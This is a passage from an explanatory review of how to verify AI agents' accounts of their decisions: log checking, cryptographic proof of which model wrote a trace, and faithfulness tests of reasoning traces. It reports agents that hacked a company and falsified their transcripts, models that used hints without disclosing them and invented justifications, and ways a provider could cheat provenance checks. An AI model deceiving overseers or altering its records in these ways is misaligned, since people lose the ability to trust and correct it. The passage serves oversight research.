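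A checker must therefore match the object, version and conditions in a claim to the records, as well as the action. Yang and colleagues built a detector that does this by comparing each claim with the session's records. It flagged 87% of the false or unsupported claims the researchers had identified, while its underlying language model flagged 60% when simply asked to find such claims. About one in eleven of the detector's alarms was false.

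A claim can be matched to a log only if the log contains the necessary details. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe a log showing that an agent queried a database, but not what it asked for or what the database returned. They prove that if a log omits a field that a rule depends on, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent followed the rule, however many events the log contains. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) gives the example of a tool history showing that an agent sent a message, but not which user request authorized the recipient. To support claim 3, the log would have to identify the certificate and its version, because B may have certificates for several products, some of them expired.

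Citations raise the same problem, since a source can exist without supporting the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested three models on biomedical research questions. Of roughly 4,600 citations to real sources, one language-model judge rated 15.9% as not supporting the claim, and another rated 10.6% that way. The judges read only titles and abstracts, so they may have missed support elsewhere in a paper. But many of the remaining citations offered only partial support. For the model with the best record, the first judge rated 41% of cases as full support and 46% as partial support.

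An agent may cite a source that supports its claim but have gotten the claim from somewhere else. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes work by van Dort and Heuss on a model that retrieves documents before it answers. They found that whether the model attached a citation was separable from whether the cited passage was the source of the statement.

### Missing and altered records

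A log must be complete before a missing entry can prove that an agent did not take an action. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, points out that protecting a log against tampering does not establish that it is complete, because an action that was never logged leaves no gap.

If several logs lose entries independently, we can use their overlap to estimate how many actions are missing from all of them. Suppose one log contains 80 actions, another contains 60, and 48 appear in both. The first log contains 48 of the second log's 60 actions, or 80%. If it also contains 80% of all actions, there were about 100. The two logs together contain 92 different actions, so about eight are missing from both.

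Theodoro tested a more elaborate version by replaying recorded agent sessions while repeatedly shutting down parts of the logging system. The method combined the logs with a record of the final state of the agent's environment, such as which files had changed. Its 95% interval for the number of actions contained the true number in 269 of 277 usable runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of data problems, and counting them all as failures lowers the success rate from 97% to 90%. Without the record of the final state, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs.

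The method can also fail without warning. In one simulation, the logs were 20% more likely to lose actions that left no trace in the final state. The interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time and was barely wider than before. An agent that selectively hid its actions could cause a similar error. The method estimates only how many actions are missing, so the manager could not use it to find out whether the agent had opened B's brochure.

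Agents may also change the record. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing worked together to hack the AI company Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined, though only on a small scale. Zhang recommends that the data system write the log itself and store it where the agent cannot change it. Signatures and timestamps can help reveal later changes, but they cannot show that an entry was true when the agent wrote it.

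## Proving which model produced the text

Every fact in an agent's account can match outside records even if someone rewrote the trace after the order went wrong, or a cheaper model wrote it. To establish where a text came from, the receiver needs evidence of which model produced it, from what input, and when. Five tools can supply some of this evidence, listed here from weakest to strongest by how firmly they tie a text to a model: a hash published before the decision, a signed log, attestation by protected hardware, a second run of the model, and a zero-knowledge proof.

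### A hash published before the decision

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, called a hash. Changing one comma produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. Suppose the valve company's software hashes the purchasing agent's trace at 14:05 and sends the hash to the manager. The agent then places the order at 14:10. If the trace that the manager later receives matches the hash, the text existed at 14:05 and nobody has changed it since.

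The manager can't work out the trace from its hash, but if the text is short and predictable, anyone could guess it and check the guess against the hash. Adding a long random string to the file before hashing prevents this. Cryptographers call the result a commitment. It is hiding, because it reveals nothing about the content, and binding, because the sender can't later pass off different content as the original.

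A hash doesn't show who wrote the file. A dishonest sender could also commit to two traces, one favoring A and one favoring B, and reveal only the convenient one. The receiver therefore has to insist on a single commitment per decision.

### Signed logs and draft standards

A digital signature ties a file to whoever holds a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a standard format for signed logs of agents' work. The format has separate entries for messages, tool calls, tool results, reasoning and system events, and it distinguishes the recording software from the agent being recorded. A related IETF draft, *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), adds an outside register that issues a receipt for each record, so nobody can later deny that the record existed.

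IETF's *Verifiable Agent Conversations*, an introduction to the format, states that "A signature proves the signer — not the truth of the contents." This is a narrower claim than the one in earlier IETF slides, which promised "cryptographic proof that recorded = actual behavior". If the recording software attributes a trace to the wrong model, the signature is still valid. A provider's signature also adds little when the provider itself is under suspicion. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that a signed receipt is a statement by the party that may be cheating.

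### Protected hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that the machine's owner can neither read nor alter. In a process called attestation, the chip hashes the program and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. If the sealed program loads a known model and signs the model's output, a customer can confirm that the text came from this program without having to trust the machine's owner.

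The customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead. According to Song, this means trusting the manufacturer's keys, its built-in software, and the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing. This kind of attestation also requires particular GPUs (the graphics processors that run most language models) and does not work on Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium chips.

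### Running the model again

A checker that has the model can run it again on the same input and compare the results. The two runs often differ even when everyone is honest, because computers round as they calculate, so the order of the steps affects the result. A machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. GPUs split long sums into pieces, and the split depends on the type of GPU, the software and the number of requests in the batch.

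These tiny differences matter when two candidate tokens have almost equal scores. In tests on two small Llama models, *MarginGate* (2026) found that changing only the batch size altered between 0.32% and 0.59% of tokens. If each token independently had a 0.4% chance of changing, a 500-token trace would have a 13% chance of coming out the same. Once one token differs, the model continues from a different text. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites tests on 12 combinations of hardware and settings in which reasoning models' outputs diverged within about 100 tokens on practically every problem.

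Checkers avoid this snowballing by feeding the provider's whole text into the model and computing, for each position, what the model would do after the provider's earlier tokens. This is much faster than generating the text token by token because the model can process all positions at once. The checker then needs a rule for how much difference to tolerate.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) checks which model produced a text by comparing numbers inside the model. Every 32 tokens, the provider records the 128 largest values in the model's last layer and packs them into a 258-byte fingerprint. Large values work best because rounding disturbs small ones more. The checker recomputes the values and compares their scale and their digits separately. In the low-precision format that most providers use, the digits range from 0 to 127. For this format, the text passes if at most 38 values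 differ in scale and the digits of the others differ by at most 10 on average and 8 at the median. In tests on three small models, the method caught every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single threshold of this kind misses subtler changes, such as storing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) with fewer digits to save money. It also identifies a more fundamental problem. The fingerprints show that the model processed the text, but not that it generated it, so a dishonest provider could write any text, run the model over it, record the fingerprints and pass perfectly.

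Their own method also checks how the model selected each token. The software adds a random number to each candidate's score and picks the highest total. If provider and checker use the same seed, the starting value for the random numbers, they should nearly always pick the same token, and in the tests they did so more than 98% of the time. When they differ, the checker measures

gap = total of the checker's choice − total of the provider's token.

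The checker's totals might be 7.31 for "cost" and 7.30 for "price". If the provider's text has "price", the gap is 0.01, which rounding could explain. If it has a word with a total of 3.1, the gap is 4.21, which rounding is very unlikely to explain. The checker averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with those from honest runs on trusted hardware. With 300 tokens, this comparison almost perfectly separated honest runs from runs with weights cut to four bits each.

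The tolerance depends on which honest runs the checker uses to set it. When Karvonen and colleagues pooled runs from two types of GPU, a small change in one model's randomness setting became harder to detect. Averaging over a text also detects a wrong model more reliably than it detects a single altered word, though one word may be what matters in a trace. The provider must not choose the seed, because it could then generate twenty traces with different seeds and hand over the one that reads best.

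*IMMACULATE* (2026) sets its tolerance differently, by how far a run strays from an ideal full-precision run. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tries to remove the need for tolerance. Repeated runs matched in every bit when the GPU type, software versions, number format and batch size were all fixed, except with a few software routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary processor, and validated it on a full pass through a model with 4 billion weights. If providers recorded these details, they could no longer blame a mismatch on rounding, and the exact rounding errors would help identify the hardware.

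The checker needs the weights and the full input for all of these methods, and also the seed for some. A customer of a closed model doesn't have the weights or anything else the provider keeps hidden. An auditor could rerun the model for the customer, but the customer would then have to trust the auditor.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. A language model provider can publish a commitment to the model's weights, then prove that those weights produce a given output from a given input. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents such a system, FlashProve, as a defense against routing services that secretly substitute a cheaper model and against attackers who tamper with replies.

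The provider encodes a record of every step of the model's calculation, as in a probabilistically checkable proof, so that a few random checks are likely to expose a false step. It then commits to the encoded record, and a hash of that commitment determines which entries it must reveal. The provider therefore cannot know which entries will be checked before it commits. Random masking keeps the revealed values from disclosing the model's weights.

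Such a proof needs an exact rule for every step, and ordinary GPU rounding does not provide one. Developers therefore replace the model with a version that calculates only in whole numbers. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) calculates with remainders after division by a prime of about 2.1 billion, so a larger total would wrap around to a small one, and a cheating provider could pass off a wrong sum as right. To prevent this, the constraints must also keep every total below the prime.

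Proving times have fallen quickly. FlashProve handles Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve processes about 110 tokens a second on one GPU, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. It reaches that speed by proving 24 requests together, an average of about nine seconds per 1,024-token request. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a check for open models that needs less computation, gives 58.8 seconds for a single request. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves only a sample of the calculation for Llama-2-70B, which uses all of its 70 billion parameters for every token.

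| System | Model | Text per proof | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion parameters) | 1,024 tokens | 9 seconds in a batch, 59 alone | 17 to 21 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B (32 billion) | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | 19 seconds |
| *Seal, Then Sample* | Llama-2-70B (70 billion) | One run of the model | 13.9 hours, including the run | 46 seconds |

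The times are not directly comparable. Nearly all of the 13.9 hours went on running the whole-number version of Llama, not on the proof. FlashProve needs 72 to 94 times the GPU time of an ordinary run, while Sable needs 41 to 50 times the GPU time of its own whole-number version. At public GPU prices, a Sable proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, which would be trivial for a $41,000 order. But the longest text in Sable's tests was 16,384 tokens, and an agent that reads files and calls tools for hours can easily exceed that.

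The systems also prove different things. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the model's top choice after the preceding text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but against a looser standard. Solberg points out that FlashProve does not check the random selection of tokens, and that a reply that has been cut short still passes as complete. Someone could therefore remove the end of a trace, where the model reversed its conclusion, without invalidating the proof. Sable checks every token, the random selection and the stopping point, but someone could reconstruct the model's weights from about 20,000 proofs, so it suits only models whose weights are already public.

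A proof about the whole-number version of a model does not apply to the original, so a provider can prove where a trace came from only if it used the whole-number version to write it. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same top choice as the original at only 86.3% of positions. This need not make it worse. Sable's versions of two newer Qwen models scored within two percentage points of the originals on two standard tests.

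Song avoids this by checking random samples of the original calculation, each with a tolerance for rounding. But at the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. The check may be enough to catch a provider that uses a cheaper model throughout, but it is far too lenient to authenticate the wording of a trace. Lowering the share that can be replaced to 10% takes 2,073 samples instead of 315, or about 6.6 times as much checking. Song's full demonstration used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

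The code that makes or checks a proof may also contain mistakes. FlashProve's developers proved its main guarantees in Lean but, according to Pogorelec, do not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match. Someone has to compare them by hand, as with any translation of an informal claim into a formal one.

### ExpProof: proving that an explanation followed the method

Cryptographic proofs can cover an explanation as well as a decision. In *ExpProof*, Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) consider a bank that uses a secret model to reject a loan application and must explain why. The bank has an incentive to give an explanation that the applicant can't contest. It could make decisions with one model and generate explanations from a less objectionable one, or adjust the explanation method until the explanation looks harmless.

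ExpProof uses an explanation method called LIME, which fits a simple model around one input:

1. Create many slightly altered copies of the application, for example with a higher income or a smaller loan.
2. Run the bank's model on each copy.
3. Give more weight to copies that are closer to the real application.
4. Find the weighted sum of the applicant's features that best matches the model's answers, and report the features with the largest weights.

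In symbols, if *f*(*zᵢ*) is the model's answer for copy *zᵢ* and πᵢ is the weight given to that copy, LIME chooses feature weights *w* that minimize

Σ πᵢ (*f*(*zᵢ*) − *w* · *zᵢ*)² + |*w*|₁,

where the last term, the sum of the sizes of the feature weights, favors explanations that use few features.

Before any application arrives, the bank commits to its model's weights and to a secret random number. The applicant then sends a second random number, and the sum of the two determines the altered copies, so neither side can choose copies that produce a convenient explanation. The bank returns a decision and an explanation, along with a proof that it correctly created the copies, ran the committed model on them and calculated the fit.

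For the last part, the bank supplies extra numbers instead of proving every step of its search for the best fit. The checker can use them to calculate a lower limit on the formula's value that holds for every choice of *w*. If the value for the bank's fit is close to that limit, no other fit can be much better.

Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three standard financial and census datasets, with 300 altered copies per explanation. A proof took at most about 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check, and was about 13 kilobytes long. But the neural networks had only two layers of 16 units each. Even at FlashProve's nine seconds per request, proving 300 runs of a large language model would take about 45 minutes, not counting ExpProof's other steps.

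The main limitation is that the proof shows that the bank followed LIME's instructions, but not that LIME explains the decision. Suppose the bank's model approves applicants whose income and requested loan are both above average or both below it, and rejects everyone else. For an applicant very close to average on both, raising income helps in about half of the altered copies and hurts in the other half. If all copies count equally, the best weighted sum gives near-zero weights to the only two features that affect the decision, so the explanation would be useless even though the proof would be valid.

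A similar failure occurs when an applicant is far from the border between approval and rejection. The model then gives the same answer for every altered copy, so LIME has nothing to explain. Yadav and colleagues built a variant that first searches for the nearest point with the opposite answer and explains the decision there. This raised the average time to produce a proof from 1.2 to 4.9 minutes. They acknowledge that ExpProof would not detect whether a bank had trained its model to give biased decisions and innocent explanations, which a bank could do.

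A language model's account of its own decision has the same limitation in a stronger form. LIME at least tests how the decision varies with the input, whereas here the method is only to ask the model and record its answer. If the manager asks the purchasing agent why it chose B, a zero-knowledge proof could establish that the committed model replied "because of the price". Claim 6, that price was the reason, would remain as uncertain as before.

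### Claim 8 and the hidden trace

Claim 8 in the purchasing note is "I wrote this text before deciding." The manager could check it by combining a hash of the trace from 14:05 with a proof that the named model wrote it. The hash alone rules out later rewriting. The proof is still needed to identify the model, but by itself it doesn't show when the text was written, because the company could run the model and produce the proof weeks later.

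The manager would also need a hash of the agent's original input. Otherwise, if B's brochure had influenced the choice, the company could remove the brochure, run the agent again and give the manager a valid proof of origin for the new trace instead of the original one.

With this evidence, the manager would know that the model wrote the text before it placed the order. But timestamps cannot show whether the model had already made its choice when it began writing, as it sometimes had in the experiments by Yu and colleagues.

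Most customers of the large AI companies can't do this check, because they receive only a summary of the trace or nothing. Hashing the summary would only prove when it existed. The provider could instead publish a hash of the full trace with each reply, and show the trace to an auditor if there was a dispute. Song's system is designed to prove that a reply followed from a trace without revealing the trace. It doesn't cover summaries written by another model, but Song suggests that the provider could commit to that model too. The customer would then know which model summarized which trace, but would still have no proof that the summary was accurate.

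## Testing whether the stated reasons changed the decision

A manager can know which model wrote the purchasing agent's trace, and when, without knowing whether price was the reason the agent chose B. Testing Claim 6 requires an experiment. An engineer can give the agent the same files with B's quote raised from $4.10 to $5.10 and see which supplier it picks. If price determined the choice, the agent should switch to A, which still quotes $4.60.

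The engineer has to change the price everywhere the agent could read it, because an agent that finds two prices for B may react to the conflict rather than to the price. The new price also has to be believable, because the agent might treat a quote of $50 as a typo.

The engineer needs many runs at each price to tell an effect from chance. Suppose the agent picks B 70% of the time whatever B charges. With only ten runs at each price, the two counts will still differ by three or more about 22% of the time, which could look like an effect of price. With 100 runs at each price, a gap of 30 percentage points would almost never arise by chance. Chance also affects automated detectors of unfaithful traces. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) traced over 80% of the instability in such detectors' verdicts to random seeds. Combining the verdicts from four seeds made existing detectors almost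 as dependable as the paper's new detector, which was designed for stability.

Reruns show how the agent tends to choose from these files, but the actual order came from a single run. If the agent picks B in 97 of 100 runs at the low price and in 4 of 100 at the high price, price almost certainly made the difference in that run too. If it instead picks B in 70 runs at the low price and 45 at the high price, then at least 25 of the 70 runs that ended with B would have gone the other way at the high price, because only 45 runs ended with B there. At most 55 would have, because the agent chose A in only 55 runs at that price. The probability that price decided this particular order is therefore between 36% and 79%, and more reruns of the same kind will not narrow the range.

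### When either of two reasons is enough

The test can also miss a real cause. Suppose the agent picks B if B is cheaper, and also picks B if it has read B's brochure. If both conditions hold, changing only one of them leaves the decision the same, so the test detects neither cause.

| | Brochure in the files | Brochure removed |
|---|---|---|
| B is cheaper | Picks B | Picks B |
| B is more expensive | Picks B | Picks A |

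An engineer who starts from the original files and changes one thing at a time will see the agent pick B every time, and may conclude that neither price nor the brochure mattered. The engineer has to change both to find that either one was enough by itself. Testing every combination of ten suspected influences would take 1,024 versions of the files and, at 100 runs each, more than 100,000 runs. Testing each influence with all the others removed takes fewer runs, but misses influences that work only together.

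The opposite problem arises if the agent picks B only when B is cheaper and the brochure is there. Raising B's price changes the choice, so claim 6 appears to pass. But removing the brochure also changes the choice, so claim 7, that the brochure had no influence, is false. If the choice changes when the price rises, price was one of the reasons, but the manager could easily conclude that it was the only one.

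### Hints that models use but do not mention

Testing for the brochure's influence requires knowing about the brochure, so researchers plant an influence themselves. Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023, using cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues shifted the models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention the cues.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to two models that write long traces, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They asked each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, kept the cases where the model used it, and checked whether the trace mentioned the hint. Some hints were harmless, such as a note that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer. Others paired the answer with a statement that the model had gained unauthorized access to the system.

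When Claude used a hint, it mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and R1 did so 39% of the time. For hints that involved unauthorized access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The traces that omitted the hints were longer on average, so the models were not leaving them out to save space.

The researchers then tried to get Claude to mention hints more often by training it on hard math and coding problems, where it would have more use for its trace. The rate rose at first but leveled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a further experiment, they rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to do so in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. They often made up a justification instead. In Anthropic's illustration, the model must choose which of four things increases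 the risk of cancer, and a hint points to fish. The model argues at length for fish without mentioning the hint.

Anthropic acknowledges that the setup was artificial and that the questions were easy enough to answer without written reasoning. A model that has to work through a harder task in writing may be less able to leave out what it used.

Later models mention hints more often, though not reliably. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint, each pointing to a wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if adding it changed the model's answer to the hinted one, which happened 10,276 times. In these cases, the traces acknowledged the hint between 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of the time. A model's parameter count was a poor predictor of how often it acknowledged the hint.

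DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgment rate was 74.8%, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's experiment. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgments. The judging method alone makes a large difference. One judge found acknowledgments in 69.7% of all cases, while a keyword search followed by three models judging the remaining cases found them in 82.6%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two figures were 68.3% and 98.9%. Readers therefore need to know how the hints were worded and what counted as an acknowledgment to interpret an acknowledgment rate.

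The rate also varied by type of hint. Models acknowledged a hint from a stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but a claim that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation only 35.5% of the time. Young ran each question once with each hint, so in some cases an unsure model may have changed its answer for another reason and landed on the hinted one by chance. Such cases would make the models look less faithful than they are. The figures exclude hints that matched the answer a model would have given anyway, because of the problem of two sufficient reasons.

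A customer who sees only the final answer, like the purchasing manager with only the note, learns much less than one who can also read the reasoning trace. By a rough keyword count, acknowledgments of the hint appeared in about 87.5% of traces and about 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, one of OpenAI's downloadable models, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%.

### Influences that arrive through a tool

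In most hint tests, the hint is in the user's message, but the purchasing agent reads a brochure through a tool that opens files. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether this difference matters. In one of their scenarios, a county board is about to vote on resettling refugees, and the model has information about the user's political views. The information is either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model has to infer the views. It appears either in the user's message or in a tool result, with identical wording in both places.

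The researchers counted how many answers followed the user's views and how many of those came with a trace in which the model stated that it was tailoring its answer. A trace that only mentioned the user's views did not count. They combined the two rates:

unreported tailoring = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those whose trace records the decision).

If half of the answers follow the cue and 60% of those come with a recorded decision, the rate of unreported tailoring is 20%.

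All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the information came through a tool, and less often when they had to infer the user's views. Unreported tailoring was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool results than for user messages. Instructing the models to attribute all relevant information to its source narrowed this gap for seven models and widened it for four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because unreported tailoring rose for user messages. Telling the models that a monitor would read their reasoning did not reliably help either.

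Gema and colleagues also asked another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to detect tailored answers. Given a tailored answer and an untailored one, it would rate the tailored one as more likely to be tailored about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Showing it the trace as well as the answer helped slightly when the information about the user's opinions came from the user, but made no detectable difference when it came from a tool. The study didn't test a seller's advertising, and the researchers wrote the tool calls themselves. Even so, the direction of the results suggests that an agent's trace is least informative about influence that comes through tools, which is the kind that worries the purchasing manager.

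### Cutting the trace short

An engineer who has the trace can also edit it and see whether the decision changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) tested this by cutting traces short, inserting mistakes and rewording steps. It found that larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks studied.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) explains that cutting a trace short tests whether the model needs the rest of it, while inserting a mistake tests whether the text constrains what follows. Suppose an engineer changes B's price in the purchasing agent's trace from $4.10 to $5.10, leaves the quotes alone and lets the agent continue. If the agent switches to A, it was relying on the price in the trace. If it stays with B, it may have been ignoring its trace, or it may have checked the quote again and noticed the mistake,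 and the engineer can't tell which unless the agent writes that it is correcting the figure.

Yu and colleagues turned the first kind of edit into a score. Let *p*(*k*) be the probability that the model gives its eventual answer if it has to stop after the first *k* tokens of its trace, and let *p*(*T*) be the probability after all *T* tokens. The trace's causal importance is

(1/*T*) × Σ JS(*p*(*k*), *p*(*T*)), summed over *k* = 1 to *T*.

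JS, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two probabilities are:

JS(*p*, *r*) = *H*((*p* + *r*)/2) − (*H*(*p*) + *H*(*r*))/2, where *H*(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*).

The divergence is zero when the probabilities are equal. Suppose a trace has four tokens, and the probability of "B" is 0.5 after each of the first three and 0.95 after the fourth. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence between 0.5 and 0.95 is about 0.21, so the score is 3 × 0.21/4, or about 0.15. If the probability is 0.95 from the first token on, the score is zero, because the model had already settled on "B".

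Their other score, sufficiency, measures whether the trace leads a reader to one answer. They delete the answer *y* from the trace to get a shortened version *t*′, and ask a second model what the answer is, once with the question *q* and once without it:

sufficiency = 1 if the reader's answer from (*q*, *t*′) equals its answer from *t*′ alone, and 0 otherwise.

A trace that omits necessary steps can still score high if the reader fills them in. A low score is more informative, because a reader who needs the question to reach the answer has learned little from the trace.

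Yu and colleagues applied both scores to Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, before and after reinforcement learning on 40 puzzle tasks. The training rewarded only correct answers. It made the model more accurate, but causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1. Both scores rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

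This is probably because the model could learn many of the puzzles without using a trace. To test this, the researchers trained a second copy to answer immediately. It did about as well as the copy that wrote traces on tasks where both scores had ended low, but was 18 points less accurate on tasks where either score had ended high.

On eight tasks where causal importance and sufficiency had both been close to zero, showing the model 64 traces from a stronger model before reinforcement learning was enough to raise causal importance to about 0.4 and sufficiency to about 0.65 by the end of training. Accuracy rose too. Adding either score to the reward also raised that score, without any example traces and without reducing accuracy. Rewarding one score generally raised the other as well.

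A model rewarded for sufficiency could inflate its score by copying the question into its trace. Yu and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement with paraphrases of the question removed, and most models still showed a gain. Even so, a score is weaker evidence after it has been used as a reward, because the model has learned to produce high values. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) examines whether training for one measure of faithfulness improves others. It compares tests that edit the trace with tests that remove the knowledge behind a step from the model, and finds that the two are related but that improvements carry over better in one direction than the other.

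A receiver can use the two scores to place a trace in one of four groups. The examples below are possible traces from the purchasing agent.

| | A reader can check the trace | A reader cannot check the trace |
|---|---|---|
| The decision depends on the trace | The agent compares bids and certificates before it settles on B. An error in the comparison could explain a bad order. | The agent writes "B looks like the usual pick" and follows that thought. The manager has a real reason but cannot test it. |
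| The decision does not depend on the trace | The agent has settled on B and then writes the same careful comparison. The manager can confirm the facts but learns nothing about the choice. | The agent has settled on B and then writes that it weighed all relevant factors. The manager learns almost nothing. |

Even a trace in the top left group may be unfaithful, because high scores on both measures show how the decision depended on the text but not what led the agent to write that text. If the brochure makes the agent look for reasons to prefer B, the agent may write a checkable argument for B and then follow it. Cutting the trace short would change the decision, and a reader could follow every step, but the trace would not mention the brochure.

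Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, look for unstated dependence within the trace. For each step, they identify the earlier steps that are enough to justify it, then measure how much the model's probability of writing the step also depends on the rest of the trace. For example, a comparison of prices may be enough to justify "choose B". If an earlier remark about B's reputation also makes the model more likely to write "choose B", that extra dependence counts as unfaithful. In their experiments on math and multi-step questions, this kind of unfaithfulness had only a weak or inconsistent relationship with whether the answer was correct. A manager who wanted to know how an agent made its decisions therefore could not rely on its record of getting them right.

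### Which steps change the answer

Causal importance is a score for the whole trace. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure the importance of each step. They stop the trace just before a step, let the model finish it 50 times, and count how often it reaches the answer it originally gave. They do the same from just after the step. The importance of the step is

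probability of the original answer after the step − probability of that answer before it.

In one trace, for a competition geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the setup and should check again. This had no effect on the probability of its final answer. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of one point. In that step it found a wrong sign, and the probability rose from about 52% to about 94%. A reader could not tell from the wording of the two steps that only the second affected the probability.

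Du and colleagues counted a reasoning step as consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it changed the probability by more than ten percentage points. Only about 2% of steps in the traces of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, qualified. They then asked other language models to identify these steps by reading the trace, and compared the results with a ceiling, the score from using half of the reruns to predict the other half. The best model without special training scored one-ninth of the ceiling on one set of problems and one-sixth on another.

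Judges trained for the task did better, but mainly on traces that ended in a wrong answer, where they reached about half of the ceiling, compared with only 10% to 20% on traces that ended in a correct answer. Part of this difference may come from traces in which the model suddenly gives a wrong answer at the end, which is easy to spot. A person trying to find the step in an agent's trace that determined its decision probably faces the same difficulty, although the experiments tested only model judges.

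Du and colleagues also measured steps in a hint test, using stories whose writers ask whether they behaved badly. They chose stories where most people thought the writer was in the wrong, and added a cue suggesting the opposite. The cue raised the share of the model's answers that agreed with it from 37% to 95%. The share of traces with at least one consequential step fell from 58% without the cue to 15% with it, because the model was usually certain to give the suggested answer before it began to write.

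A step with an importance of zero can still be relevant. Du and colleagues give the example of a logic problem that a strong model always solves. A step that works out part of the formula may be necessary, in that a mistake there could lead to a wrong answer, but its importance is zero because the model was going to get it right anyway. The same applies to claim 6. If the agent always notices that B is cheaper, writing this down will not change the probability that it chooses B. Price can still be the reason for the choice, which can be tested by changing the quote rather than the sentence.

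The method also takes a lot of computation. Running fifty continuations from each of 300 steps means 15,000 partial runs, and the estimate at each step still has a standard error of about seven percentage points when it is near 50%. If the agent orders goods or sends messages, every run would have to take place in a simulation.

### Predicting what the agent would do next

A useful explanation should let its reader predict what the agent would do in other cases, a property researchers call counterfactual simulatability. If the agent says "I chose B because of the price", a reader can predict that it would have picked A if B had quoted $5.10, and would still have picked B without the brochure. A reader can't predict anything from "I weighed all relevant factors".

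An engineer could test this by preparing 20 altered versions of the files. Before the agent runs on them, one group of readers would predict its choices from the files alone, and another from the files and the note. The group without the note is needed because the purchasing rules already suggest that the agent will take the lowest bid. If both groups predict 17 of the 20 choices correctly, the note has not improved the predictions. In some cases, the stated reason and a suspected hidden one should point to different suppliers, because otherwise an agent that always follows the brochure could appear to follow the price.

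Developers could also train models to pass such tests. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose rewarding a model for consistency between its descriptions of itself and its behavior. A model might state that it would refuse one request but not another. The trainer then gives it both requests and scores the set of answers:

φ = 0 if the description matches the behavior, and −1 if it does not.

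Training raises the average of φ over many such sets. It must also keep rewarding good answers to ordinary questions, because a model that refused every request could describe itself perfectly.

Pres and colleagues distinguish training a model to describe its behavior accurately from training it to behave as it describes. If the purchasing agent claims to decide on price but actually follows brochures, the first kind of training would teach it to report that it follows brochures, and the second would teach it to decide on price. The manager might prefer the second result, but it would not make the original note more accurate. Someone would also need to test the trained model on kinds of cases that were not in its training, because it could learn to describe itself correctly only in familiar ones.

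Perfect predictions would still not identify a single mechanism. One agent might compare the two quotes, while another looks only at a "lowest bid" label that the company's software attaches to one of them. If the engineer changes only the prices and the software updates the label to match, both agents will make the same choices. Mohammad and colleagues prove more generally that if a faithful mechanism and an unfaithful one respond identically to every intervention in a test, no detector that relies on those responses can tell them apart. The engineer can add interventions, such as moving the label without changing the prices, or look for evidence in the model's internal activity.

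### When answers and actions disagree

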